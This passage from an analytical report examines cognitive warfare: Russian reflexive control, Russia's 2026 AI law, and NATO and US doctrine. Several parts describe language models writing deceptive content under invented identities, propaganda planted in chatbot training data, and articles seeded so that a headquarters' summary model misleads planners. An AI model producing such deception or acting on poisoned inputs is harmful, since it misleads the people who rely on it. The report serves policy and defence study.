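Next they supply the reasons, each of which Russian authors call an "information packet". A packet may convey a risk, a motive or a false certainty, and it works by simulating something absent or disguising something real. The general sends real bridging lorries north in daylight, puts inflatable missile launchers beside the road (Russia has made inflatable copies of its S-300 air defence system) and has a dummy headquarters send heavy radio traffic. In the south his troops move only at night and keep off the radio. Everything the opponent sees confirms what he already thought about the cautious general, and the opponent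 is determined not to be late this time.

The staff then watch the opponent's brigade. By Wednesday noon, one of its three battalions has left for the bridge. The opponent may have been deceived, or he may be hedging. The general corrects the plan by shelling the far end of the bridge. By nine in the evening the other two battalions have followed, and at dawn the brigade is eight hours from the ford.

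The opponent could easily have deceived the general instead. If a drone had shown the opponent that the lorries were empty, he could have sent one battalion north as a decoy and hidden the other two near the ford. The general would then have acted on reasons the opponent had prepared for him. Russian writers use the term "reflexive superiority" for the advantage of the side that better understands how the other decides.

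The institute's primer describes a real operation with a similar structure. Early in 2023 Russia held small exercises with Belarusian forces near the Ukrainian border while rumours spread of an attack from the north. The institute judges that Moscow probably wanted to tie down Ukrainian troops there and hinder Ukraine's preparations for its summer counteroffensive. It reports that Ukraine's military had to dispute the rumours, but it does not report that Kyiv kept any brigade in the north because of them. Ukraine had reason to guard that border anyway, since Russian troops had crossed it the year before.

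Reflexive control can cover almost anything, which limits its value as an explanation. Thomas collects around twenty uses of the idea from Russian writings and behaviour, including air defence, negotiations, nuclear deterrence, the publication of Russia's military doctrine and the emails to Navalny's supporters. If every trick that makes someone act against his own interests counts as reflexive control, calling an operation reflexive control adds little to what we know about it.

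The large Russian literature on the mental sphere does not prove that the army is good at operating in it. In 2015 two Russian authors, Kazakov and Kiriushin, were still proposing a dedicated force to study opponents, prepare information packets and advise commanders on using them, presumably because they thought the army lacked one.

### Where a language model would fit

The Russian articles on reflexive control that Thomas translates predate ChatGPT, but some describe tasks for computers. Chausov, writing in the navy's journal in 2017, wanted to use calculation and modelling to predict how a situation would develop, which is part of modelling the opponent. An article from 2006 proposed replacing true data with false data inside the enemy's own networks, which is a way to supply him with reasons for his decisions.

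Analysts of current Russian activity mostly find generative AI being used to supply content. The RUSI study summarised by The Geopost describes AI-written articles that imitate Western media, and automated accounts that debate one another to simulate spontaneous public opinion.

In the river example, a language model could help the staff work out how the opponent thinks. It could summarise thousands of intercepted messages and everything he had published, and play his part in a rehearsal. But his private doubts are probably not in those texts, so the model might simulate a plausible average officer instead. The staff would discover the mistake only when the brigade failed to move.

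Generative AI would help most with the packets. It could write a day's radio traffic for the dummy headquarters, or forty complaints from residents about the closed northern road. But the general's opponent trusts drones more than residents, and text can't put lorries on a road. Forty complaints about traffic on an empty road might even give the plan away.

A model could also translate intercepts as they arrive, but a report of a single battalion marching north is just as ambiguous when the staff read it sooner. Faster correction can also do harm, because the opponent's scouts need time to notice something, believe it and report it. If the general changes his story every twenty minutes, they may well notice the changes instead.

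This suggests that language models are most useful for reflexive control against people who learn about a situation mainly from text, such as newspaper editors, voters or ministers far from the front. A newer route is to influence the chatbots that an opponent's staff may consult for background. Russian actors have tried to get propaganda into the material that models learn from, most famously through the Pravda network of websites.

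Reflexive control is poorly suited to mental war. It requires a particular decision to influence and a way to tell whether the opponent has made it. Ilnitsky's mental war is aimed at a whole society and may take a generation to work, so planners would have almost nothing to observe and no sensible moment to correct course.

### Foreign models as carriers of foreign values

Defence of the mental sphere has had a clearer effect on Russian policy. Varfolomeeva quotes Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin telling an international forum in 2024 that ChatGPT and GigaChat, the chatbot of the state-owned bank Sberbank, represent "fundamentally divergent worldviews" and understand good and evil differently. His remark restricted nothing, but it is the simplest form of the official argument that someone who asks a foreign model every day about history, family or war may gradually absorb its assumptions.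 According to the RUSI study, Russian officials worry that Western AI tools could manipulate public opinion and destabilise the country ideologically.

The premise is partly reasonable, since a developer's choices affect how a model answers a question about Crimea. But in his remark, Mishustin doesn't address whether a few years of such answers would change a Russian's values.

A bill published on 18 March 2026 would have done much to act on this fear. It covered AI systems from development through to use, according to the law firm BGP. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's Sovereign AI Plan and Why It May Not Work* (2026) reports that the draft required developers of approved models to be Russian companies training on Russian data, and that Rosneft, the country's largest oil company, objected that building AI in isolation from the rest of the world was technically unworkable. Denuo's *State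 Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council on civil legislation also criticised the draft.

By June the bill no longer contained a general ban on foreign models. The daily Izvestia, which saw the final version, reported that businesses could still choose their technology and that the government would decide when sensitive areas had to use Russian models. Foreign systems already running in those areas could stay until 2032 if their data remained in Russia. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the revision also allowed Russian models to train on foreign data.

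Parliament passed the bill in July, and Putin's signature became public on 26 July. The law applies to models with at least one billion parameters that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). This threshold is low, since the Llama model that Chinese researchers turned into ChatBIT had 13 billion parameters.

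The law creates two favoured categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. Both must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values", according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. A sovereign model may contain only Russian components, while a national model may also use open foreign ones. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, and stricter rules on which models qualify follow in March 2027, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*.

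The law gave the government the power to exclude foreign models such as ChatGPT from particular uses through later regulations, but it didn't ban any of them outright.

Varfolomeeva, writing in May about the March draft, saw it as a direct extension of military thinking about the mental sphere. The final law fits that reading only in part. Lawmakers kept the values test but dropped the ban that would have protected those values most directly. According to the radio station Govorit Moskva, the law's stated aims include the security of the individual and society, but also faster development of AI, technological independence and better public administration. Much of this is ordinary industrial policy, and Denuo describes the law mainly as an incentive for developers.

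Article 6 requires developers to obtain confirmation that a model conforms to traditional values before it can count as sovereign or national, according to the community news site Linux.org.ru, which calls it odd to certify a set of numbers this way. The requirement will be hard to apply. An inspector can't tell whether a model conforms by examining its parameters. He can ask it questions, but a model that gives the expected answer about Crimea may give a different one when the question is reworded.

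Almost all the major Russian models are based on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). If foreign models do carry foreign values, many of their domestic replacements have inherited them.

Russian nationalists already suspect this. On the Telegram channels in the RUSI study, users complained that GigaChat was too kind to Lenin and Trotsky and that Russian chatbots wouldn't say clearly that Crimea is Russian. One joked that GigaChat froze when asked which coastal regions Russians most want to move to, because Crimea is on the list. Former president Dmitry Medvedev has also criticized the chatbots, according to *Sovereign Intelligence*, published by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, a Ukrainian advocacy group. These users are angry that cautious developers have built models that avoid such subjects, whereas Beijing worries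 about models that say too much.

Russia also promotes "sovereign AI" to other countries. Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, analyses the idea itself as a form of reflexive control, because a government that accepts the premise that foreign AI threatens its independence may reason its own way to policies that suit Moscow. However, a government can want its own AI for reasons unrelated to Russia, so finding the premise in another country's policy doesn't show that Moscow put it there.

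### Attack or response

The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, calls cognitive warfare Russia's "way of war, governance, and occupation". It argues that Russia can't subdue Ukraine or break up NATO by force alone, so it tries to get others to accept premises, such as the inevitability of a Russian victory, that lead them to conclude resistance is pointless. Getting them to do nothing is enough, and is much easier than getting them to agree with Russia.

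The institute's best evidence is the series of nuclear threats in 2022 and 2023, which it credits with drawing Western governments into long debates about which weapons they could safely give Ukraine. But Russia has nuclear weapons, and those governments had their own reasons to fear escalation, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from manipulation and how much from ordinary deterrence. The primer also reports clear failures. For example, when the Russian ambassador threatened Sweden in 2015 with military countermeasures if it joined NATO, Swedish support for joining rose.

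McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, gives a different account of Russian priorities. He writes that Russia's military modernisation was mainly about conventional hard power, and that Western attention to cyber and information warfare has obscured this. Some Russian theorists remind their leaders that "war will remain war". The institute counts military operations among the tools of cognitive warfare, but if that includes missile strikes, it is difficult to imagine a Russian war that would contradict its claim.

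Moscow believes it is the one under attack. McDermott quotes the historian Jacob Kipp, who wrote in 2014 that information warfare designed to destabilise Russia and its allies was one of the two threats at the core of Russian strategic culture. Russian writers have also seen reflexive control in American behaviour. In 2005, one warned that joint US-Russian modelling of nuclear deterrence offered excellent opportunities for reflexive control over the Russian side.

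*Russian Information Warfare*, an Iranian study, takes this view furthest. It interprets Russian campaigns as defensive counter-narratives from a state that feels besieged by NATO enlargement and by the "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. The study relies heavily on doctrines and official statements, in which nearly every government describes its own conduct as defence, so its sources are better evidence of how Moscow justifies its actions than of why it takes them.

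The two sides disagree less about Russian fears than they seem to. The institute reports that Russia's information security doctrine of 2000 emphasised defence against foreign psychological influence, and that Putin saw the colour revolutions as a threat to his rule. There is good evidence for its claim that Moscow works hard to shape other countries' decisions, but not for its claim that this is the centre of the Russian way of war. The defensive reading explains Russia's fear but doesn't show that its conduct is defensive. A 2015 article in *Voennaya Mysl* that the institute cites lists both the ability to stop other countries' cultural expansion and the ability to undermine their moral foundations.

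Moscow also defines an attack very broadly. Varfolomeeva traces the campaign for traditional values to the winter of 2011, when tens of thousands of people protested on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square after documented fraud in the parliamentary elections. Putin concluded that Western values had become a tool for overthrowing his government, although the protesters had a legitimate domestic grievance. By that reasoning, if a foreign chatbot gave a student in Moscow an accurate account of the 2011 elections, that account would count as part of an attack on Russia.

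## How NATO's cognitive warfare concept treats AI

NATO's work on cognitive warfare began several years before ChatGPT. James Giordano, who directs a centre on future warfare at the US National Defense University, recalls in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (2026) that he worked on the first studies from 2018. In 2020 an innovation unit at Allied Command Transformation suggested adding a "human domain" to the five domains NATO recognises: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. NATO has not done so, and its chief scientist now treats cognition as a dimension that spans all five.

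The idea gained official backing in 2021, when the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept, a long-term guide to developing the alliance's forces, made "cognitive superiority" one of its five priorities. The Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, then asked for a concept on cognitive warfare. Three workshops in 2022 drew 167 people from 20 member countries and research centres, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Workshop* (2022). A 2023 article in the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre still described the concept as "in its infancy". Allied Command Transformation was still developing it in July 2024, when it published *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024).

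NATO approved its cognitive warfare concept between July 2024 and September 2026, most likely in 2025. NATO's pages on the concept don't give a date, but *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, September 2026) calls it "recently approved" and cites it as a 2025 document. Tanna Krewson, who designed the concept, wrote the article with Peter Clarke, a main author of NATO's strategic communications doctrine. The concept belongs to both of NATO's strategic commands, the one that runs operations and the one that prepares future forces.

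### The definition and its force

A 2023 exploratory version of NATO's concept described cognitive warfare as activities, coordinated with a state's other tools of power, that aim to change people's attitudes and behaviour. The current definition, on NATO Allied Command Transformation's website, calls it "the fight for cognitive superiority". This fight involves "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities", at any stage from peacetime rivalry to open war, that aim to "gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage".

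Krewson and Clarke defend the change by comparing cognitive warfare to submarine warfare. Leaflets and social media posts are tools of cognitive warfare, just as a torpedo is a tool of submarine warfare and not another name for it. They count an action as cognitive warfare if its main purpose is to affect people's minds. Bombing a bridge qualifies if the aim is to show people that their government can't protect them, but not if the aim is to cut a supply route.

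The 360isr blog post *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do* favours the older wording, which seems right. Navies conduct submarine warfare, so the comparison with it doesn't show that cognitive warfare isn't an activity. The bridge test is more useful, but it depends on the commander's reasons, which outsiders seldom learn. The example also comes close to breaking the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians.

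Allied Command Transformation intends the concept to provide a shared account of how adversaries manipulate opinion and disrupt decisions, and to set out how NATO can become more resilient and compete. Staffs can base exercises, courses and plans on it, but a concept doesn't oblige any member to create a unit, buy a system, change a law or join an operation.

Even NATO's firmer requirements have had little effect in this area. The alliance set capability targets for strategic communications through its defence planning process, but Krewson and Clarke report that members have left most of them unmet. The one doctrinal change they point to is that NATO's manual on psychological operations now cites the cognitive warfare concept by name, the first manual in the strategic communications family to do so.

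Education is moving faster. The NATO Defense College's *The Human Mind as a Battlespace* (2026) reports that 108 people from 67 defence colleges and similar institutions met in Rome in June 2026 to discuss how to teach officers to resist manipulation. The college concluded that officers should learn "how to think, rather than what to think".

### What NATO's researchers expect of AI

The definition doesn't mention technology, and AI gets a single sentence in the command's 2024 announcement, which promises military advice on its responsible use. Krewson has written more about it. In an article that NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) summarised in its June newsletter, she calls generative AI and AI agents "accelerants". The fuel, in her account, is identity: people accept a message because it fits the group they belong to and the grievances they already have. A model can produce such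 messages faster, but it doesn't create the grievance. She also warns that the solution "cannot just be another digital or AI-based tool". (The command used Gemini and ChatGPT to help make the newsletter's pictures.)

Her idea that machine cognition is also a target has more specific consequences for language models. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to summarise local news before a deployment. An opponent could publish two hundred articles claiming that a port is closed by strikes. The claim could then appear in the morning summary even if no officer read the articles, and the planners might choose a worse port. Unlike older psychological operations, which had to get a message in front of a person, this one only has to reach the person's software.

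NATO posted the chief scientist's report on cognitive warfare in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, but the report never names language models. It does mention deepfakes and machine-learning networks that spread an adversary's message, and it groups AI with big data, biotechnology and other "technology enablers". These enablers are one of seven areas in which NATO's scientists want more research. The other six are neuroscience, behavioural science, social and cultural science, how people make sense of confusing events, the effects an attacker seeks, and the methods an attacker uses.

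The scientists describe effects at three levels. An attack may change an individual's attitudes and decisions, destabilise trust within a group, or weaken a whole society's commitment to democratic rules. Giordano instead divides effects into biological (interfering with the nervous system itself), psychological (changing how people interpret events) and social (breaking up their trust in one another and in institutions). He thinks each level can affect the others, so that a population under stress, for example, may be easier to frighten with a false report. Language models have an obvious use at the psychological and social levels, but they can do little to the nervous system except indirectly, through the distress their text causes.

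For defence, Giordano suggests using AI to spot coordinated fake accounts and to help commanders judge how the public will see an action. He also wants permanent teams to watch for early signs of cognitive attack. The chief scientist's report contains less on planning aids for commanders, but it lists a research project on AI-based assistance and automation for cognitive warfare. By April 2025 NATO had begun or planned 20 research activities on the subject, of which only six were publicly releasable. The missing discussion of language models may therefore exist in restricted work.

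NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has tested language models. NATO accredits such centres, but they sit outside its command structure and their papers aren't alliance policy. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's summary, the researchers collected about 1,000 real political texts in each of English, Lithuanian and Russian. They asked models whether each text was positive or negative, and whether it supported or opposed Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the United States or China. The models did best in English and worst in Russian, where about one classification in three may be wrong.

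Further training on the task helped most. Showing the model relevant examples helped a little, and instructions alone worked least well. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Google that almost any ministry could afford to run, performed best overall. It dates from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors.

At that rate, an analyst who used the model to label 9,000 Russian comments about a NATO exercise would get roughly 3,000 wrong labels. If the model made the same kinds of mistakes every month, she could still detect a large change in opinion. But if a new sarcastic nickname for NATO spread in October, the model's mistakes would change, and she might mistake the new vocabulary for a change in opinion. She would need fluent Russian speakers to check a sample, which is work the model was supposed to save.

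### A defensive alliance that wants superiority

NATO is a defensive alliance, which limits when it goes to war, but its rules have allowed it to try to influence foreign audiences since before the cognitive warfare concept existed. Psychological operations may target approved foreign audiences. Information operations may target the will and understanding of adversaries, potential adversaries and other parties approved by the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's top political body.

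NATO writers use "cognitive superiority" in two ways, which makes the limits less clear. In the Capstone Concept, it mostly means understanding the situation and potential adversaries better. NATO could pursue that through better intelligence, without sending a message to anyone. The cognitive warfare definition is about gaining an advantage, which a side can do by improving its own judgement or by damaging its opponent's.

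In the foreword to the chief scientist's report, NATO's chief scientist, Steen Søndergaard, writes of the need to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare", and of better ways to "predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour". A few pages later, his researchers write that their studies take "a purely defensive posture". These statements can both be true, since scientists may study only defence while their leadership wants more. But the research would be useful for attack as well as defence. A study of which messages make soldiers distrust their officers, for example, would help NATO protect its own troops and demoralise an adversary's.

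Krewson's article in the June newsletter urged NATO to "generate effects against adversarial audiences" where its legal and ethical principles allow. A month later, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Applied Cognitive Effects Newsletter* (2026) advised the alliance to explicitly distinguish defensive resilience from offensive framing, so that Russia would be less likely to misread its intentions. Krewson and Clarke's September article proposed an "Alliance Sword".

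Under the proposal, each country's civilian institutions would protect its own public, a task called the Sovereign Shield. The Sword would be a collective military effort aimed at adversaries, in peacetime as well as war. NATO would put true, openly attributed information into Russia's information space instead of waiting to rebut Russian stories. This would force Moscow to spend effort policing that space. Political leaders would agree on the limits in advance. The proposal compares this to air policing over the Baltic, where the North Atlantic Council doesn't meet to approve each interception.

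The article's proposed rules allow deception against enemy forces, but not against NATO's own publics or press. They would also forbid NATO to pretend to be someone else "when speaking to audiences entitled to our name". For those audiences, this would rule out some of the uses that Chinese military writers propose for language models, such as imitating ordinary citizens, but the article doesn't define which audiences are entitled. NATO could still use a language model to translate an attributed message into twenty languages or adapt it for different regions.

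The Shield and the Sword would be hard to separate in practice. A Russian-language video for viewers in Pskov can reach Russian speakers in Riga within minutes. Chatbots make the separation harder because a model that retrieves the video's transcript may repeat its argument to a Latvian user without saying it came from NATO. This spillover doesn't make truthful, attributed messaging illegitimate, but the military side would end up addressing some allied citizens regardless of its rules.

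Krewson and Clarke's main evidence is a comparison of two poisonings in Britain. After the attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain quickly released intelligence identifying Russian military intelligence as responsible, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. After the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in 2006, comparable intelligence took nearly a decade to become public, and no coalition formed. However, Russia had annexed Crimea between the two attacks, so other governments had more reason to act against Russia in 2018, regardless of what Britain published.

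The paper describes the evidence for influence operations of every kind as thin, and acknowledges that releasing intelligence before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine didn't prevent it. Its case rests on making an adversary's work harder and more expensive, a more modest aim than changing minds. Progress toward that aim is also easier to measure in principle, for example by counting the staff Moscow assigns to rebuttals, though Moscow is unlikely to publish the figure.

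### Shared judgement and public debate

Critics of the concept worry most about its breadth. Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, researchers in Hamburg, argued in 2024 that it is hard to study because it isn't clearly distinct from hybrid threats, foreign interference and traditional information warfare. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by design* describes their critique and a reply from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In that reply, *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare*, Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor (2026) try to specify what an attacker targets.

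The paper lists five things that hold an institution or society together: agreed ways of testing what is true, a ranking of values, a group identity, confidence in leaders and procedures, and a shared idea of where the group is heading. Damage to one can spread to the others. For example, members of a parliament deciding whether to send air defence missiles to Ukraine might dispute the intelligence service's evidence, disagree about whether Ukrainian lives justify a risk to their own cities, and stop believing that the defence ministry counts its missiles honestly. Each party could still hold meetings and draft amendments, but the parliament could no longer reach a decision that most members accept. The paper calls this loss of joint judgement "cognitive decoherence".

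They also argue that such attacks are inherently invisible because victims experience the new doubts or values as their own. The usual response of detecting an attack, finding the culprit and reacting would therefore start too late, so they want institutions to protect the five structures beforehand. ComplexDiscovery reports that they base the model on NATO documents and academic literature, not fieldwork, and concede that they don't yet have indicators to measure coherence.

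The model is more precise than NATO's definition, but its claim that attacks are invisible makes them hard to distinguish from honest politics, which changes the same five things. An opposition party wants voters to rank their values differently and imagine another future, and a newspaper that exposes a corrupt minister reduces trust in his ministry. If a successful attack feels exactly like changing one's mind, examining someone who changed his mind can't show whether he was attacked. Applying the theory therefore requires independent evidence of an attacker, such as payments, hidden accounts or stolen documents. Without it, someone could attribute almost any unwelcome shift in opinion to an enemy attack.

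The target is also very close to what Russian officers call the mental sphere. The Russian concept has helped to justify a values test for favoured AI models. NATO's writers want education and open debate instead, but a government that took charge of preserving its society's ranking of values could easily move towards a similar test.

Because of that risk, critics charge that cognitive warfare turns civilian debate into a military matter. They can point to Krewson's 2025 article on the concept, which places the "cognitive battlefield" in restaurants where families scroll on their phones in silence and says that every individual is a target. Krewson also cites figures suggesting that logical reasoning drives only 2 to 15 per cent of human thinking, though she notes that they are debated. No agreed way to count thoughts exists, and people who rely on emotion aren't necessarily easy for a stranger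 to influence.

Some of her proposals directly concern NATO's own public. The June newsletter gives military public affairs officers a key role in strengthening society against manipulation, by framing information to suit how the brain processes it. She and Clarke later insist that these officers exist to tell the truth. Officers can do both, but a truthful message designed around citizens' fears and loyalties is still a military attempt to influence them.

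Krewson calls it a misconception that cognitive warfare is incompatible with democratic values, arguing that democracies fight according to their own norms in this area as in others. She accepts that "warfare" is somewhat misleading, since civilians have to provide most of the response. Krewson and Clarke add that a military which polices what its population believes "has already abandoned the democratic values it exists to defend". Their rule of civilian control at home is a substantial answer to the charge that cognitive warfare is undemocratic, but it is only a proposal in an article on changing doctrine, and it offers no protection unless NATO adopts it.

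*War is a mind game* (Havlik and Horáček, 2026) argues that NATO's present countermeasures, such as warning people about false claims before they encounter them, don't fully address deeper psychological weaknesses. Addressing those weaknesses would involve security institutions more deeply in how citizens think. Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026) argues for replacing the single warfare label with prevention, because different kinds of manipulation work through different mental processes. That would avoid the military framing, though civilian officials can overreach too.

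The dispute would be easier to settle if NATO identified attacks by their method instead of their effect. Concealed foreign direction is a better test than falsehood or reduced trust in NATO, because Krewson's identity-based manipulation often uses true stories and many citizens oppose the alliance for their own reasons. A Spanish teacher who writes that defence money should go to hospitals is taking part in politics, while a Russian office that poses as one is conducting an influence operation. A language model sorting posts by stance could correctly label both as opposed to NATO, but an investigator would still have to find out who runs each account.

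## How US doctrine is being rewritten around cognition and AI

The United States has published no equivalent of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, but it has binding doctrine on information. The main text, Joint Publication 3-04 (September 2022), covers what the Pentagon calls operations in the information environment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these operations inform audiences, influence foreign "relevant actors", attack and exploit those actors' information and networks, and protect friendly information and networks.

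Earlier joint doctrine divided the information environment into physical, informational and cognitive dimensions. The University of Washington's *What Is Information Warfare* explains the cognitive dimension as the minds of people who send, receive and act on information. Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026) still attributes these three dimensions to Pentagon and Air Force doctrine. But Joint Publication 3-04 defines the environment by a list of social, cultural, linguistic, psychological, technical and physical factors, and the US Army's *ADP 3-13, Information* (2023) uses human, information and physical dimensions. The Army's human dimension includes both thinking and emotion.

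The newer wording applies more easily to AI. Joint Publication 3-04 covers how automated systems, as well as people, derive meaning from information, and a relevant actor can be an automated system. A language model that summarises the news for an enemy headquarters would fit that description.

Generative AI is hard to find in these manuals. Joint Publication 3-04 came out two months before ChatGPT, and the passages that the Army and the Congressional Research Service quote from it don't mention generative AI. The full text is harder to check because the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) restrict online access to holders of a military card. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-13* (2023) followed in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The Army's manual appeared that November. Its discussion of automated systems includes AI and machine learning, with the example of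 software that spots trends in public opinion around the world. It also warns that an enemy could poison a system's data, but doesn't mention models that generate text.

A 2023 Pentagon strategy gives emerging technologies a critical role in both waging and countering influence campaigns, according to Federal Times. The article singles out generative AI for its ability to imitate human interaction. As a strategy, the document sets priorities but doesn't tell a brigade staff what to do.

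### The definition Congress wanted by March

US military terms for influence were already muddled before anyone proposed adding cognitive warfare. The government has no official definition of information warfare, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Air Force uses the term anyway, although its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-13, Information Operations* notes that joint doctrine doesn't recognise this usage. The Army has stopped using "information operations". In 2010 the Pentagon renamed psychological operations "military information support operations", which caused enough confusion that some services went back to the old name.

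In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee complained of "frequent conflation of terms" and said the ambiguity contributed to a lack of strategic clarity, according to a Washington Times story reposted by the blog Station HYPO. The committee directed the defence secretary to define cognitive warfare by 31 March 2026, explain how the definition relates to existing doctrine, and say which organisations are responsible for it. It also wanted an assessment of "narrative intelligence", meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build.

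This order appears to come from a Senate committee report, though many writers attribute it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* also attributes it to the Act, but cites Senate Report 119-39, under the heading "Narrative Intelligence and Cognitive Warfare". The US Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is that report, dated 15 July 2025. It accompanied the bill S. 2296, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. By December a different bill, S. 1071, carried the text of the Act, according to the House Rules Committee's *S. 1071* (2025).

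The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no measure that requires a definition of cognitive warfare. The list is selective, so the Act could still contain one. But sources that attribute the order to the Act give no section number and cite only a heading in the Senate Armed Services Committee's report. If the order appears only in that report, missing the deadline would annoy the committee but would not break the law.

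The Pentagon missed the deadline for defining cognitive warfare, at least in public. *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026), by the independent researcher Robert Green in Small Wars Journal, reported in September that no definition had appeared and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy hadn't provided one. The Pentagon may have sent Congress a definition that neither has released. Meanwhile, a senior defence official was warning that China and Iran use cognitive warfare to "alter the thinking of entire populations", even though the Pentagon hadn't publicly said what the term covers.

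### One smear under three definitions

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a language model write 300 posts about Colonel Harris, who commands a US brigade in Poland. The posts falsely claim that she hid the cause of a soldier's death in training to protect her promotion. They appear under the names of invented relatives of her soldiers, a week before the brigade is due to practise a river crossing.

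Army doctrine already classes the posts as disinformation, which the manual defines as incomplete, incorrect or out-of-context information that someone deliberately uses to influence an audience. If Harris really had hidden the cause and the service had leaked the proof at the worst moment, the Army would call it "information for effect". Since the Army already has terms for both cases, a definition of cognitive warfare should also help the Pentagon decide when a smear is part of something larger, who should respond and how to tell whether it worked.

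Before the deadline, Charles Cleveland, Daniel Brookes and David Maxwell urged the Pentagon in a Small Wars Journal essay to start from the NATO chief scientist's report and adapt it to US law. They liked its three functions for countering cognitive warfare: reducing an adversary's ability to influence people, improving human and machine cognition, and helping people recover from an attack. They also called its language "already field-tested", which overstates how developed it is, since the report mostly sets out what scientists still need to study. Cleveland and Brookes lead a centre that promotes narrative intelligence, one of the things the Pentagon was supposed to assess.

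NATO's definition requires synchronised activities, so the smear counts as cognitive warfare if the service coordinates it with something else, such as a diplomat's demand that the brigade leave Poland. It probably doesn't count if a junior officer posts it on his own initiative and nobody follows up. Harris would have trouble applying this test because she can see the posts but not the service's plan. The definition also covers protecting an advantage, so the Army's coordinated rebuttal could count too.

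The article *Defining Cognitive Warfare* takes its definition from the paper that Rushing and colleagues posted in March 2026, so the two amount to one proposal. Rushing's team defines cognitive warfare as "a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making". They build on the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of how a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts.

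An attacker can interfere at each step. The 300 posts might fill the staff's screens on the morning they need to read river levels (observe), or persuade them that every question from a journalist is hostile (orient). Harris might hesitate over the crossing (decide), then cancel it (act). The paper calls effects that occur within minutes or days acute, and those that build up over weeks or years chronic. For example, soldiers who have come to expect their officers to lie about accidents need less evidence to believe the next smear.

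The paper distinguishes a cognitive attack from cognitive warfare. A cognitive attack is an operation that targets people's minds, usually to affect their decisions, and one batch of posts is enough to qualify. It becomes cognitive warfare when the contest lasts and both sides adapt, for instance when the Army publishes the accident report and the service responds by claiming the report is forged.

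The definition is most useful for judging whether an attack has worked. Nobody on Harris's staff has to believe the smear for it to do damage. If they spend two days answering questions and miss the good weather they need for the crossing, the attack has affected a decision without changing anyone's opinion. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* therefore recommends that commanders track how long they take to decide, which decisions they reverse and how long they need to recover, rather than reach or sentiment.

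Harris may delay the crossing because the smear has rattled her, or because she sensibly wants to check that the earlier accident won't happen again. The log would show the same two days in either case, so to measure the smear's effect, the staff would also have to estimate when she would have decided without it.

Rushing and colleagues apply their framework to a fictional country, Norland, where a rival power tries to stop an agreement on access for allied forces. During a 72-hour crisis, commanders must decide whether to halt convoys, impose curfews, name a culprit and keep to the timetable for ratifying the agreement. The attacker gains superiority, but Rushing and colleagues wrote the scenario, so the result only illustrates their method.

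The article says it validates the definition against Russian operations in the Baltic states and Chinese operations against Taiwan. But its Taiwan figures are counts of fake accounts and pieces of disinformation, which are much closer to the measures of activity it criticises than to measures of decisions. It says Baltic governments responded late, but not by how much.

Green thinks the other proposals identify the aim of cognitive warfare but not its mechanism. He defines cognitive warfare as a contest below the threshold of open conflict that shapes a population's judgements by profiling personal data. "Data is the ammunition, the model is the delivery system," he writes. Language models matter because they can turn millions of profiles into individual messages without an analyst drafting each one.

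On this view, 300 posts that make the same accusation to everyone are ordinary propaganda. They become cognitive warfare if the service steals medical and personnel records and uses them to write a different message to each family, such as telling one mother that her asthmatic son is next. Green cites Chinese breaches of the US government's personnel office, the insurer Anthem, the credit agency Equifax and the hotel chain Marriott as evidence of the theft. The breaches show that China collected the data, but not that anyone used it to tailor propaganda. The same records are also valuable for finding and recruiting spies.

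| Version of the smear | NATO's wording | Decision-centred | Data-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service posts it once and stops | Only if coordinated with other activities | An attack, but not warfare | No |
| The service keeps going for three months and rewrites the story after each rebuttal | Probably | Yes | Not without personal profiles |
| The service spends three months tailoring messages from stolen records | Probably | Yes | Yes |
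| The service does the same during open war | Probably | Yes | No |
| A US sergeant with a grudge writes the posts | No | Unclear | No |

The decision-centred wording refers to "adversaries" but doesn't require them to be foreign or to work for a state. A sergeant who feuds with his colonel online for a year, changing his story whenever she answers, therefore comes close to meeting the definition. Green's wording has a similar weakness, because an American election campaign also runs for months, uses personal data and tries to shape a population's decisions. Both definitions would work better if they specified hostile action by, or on behalf of, a foreign power or armed group.

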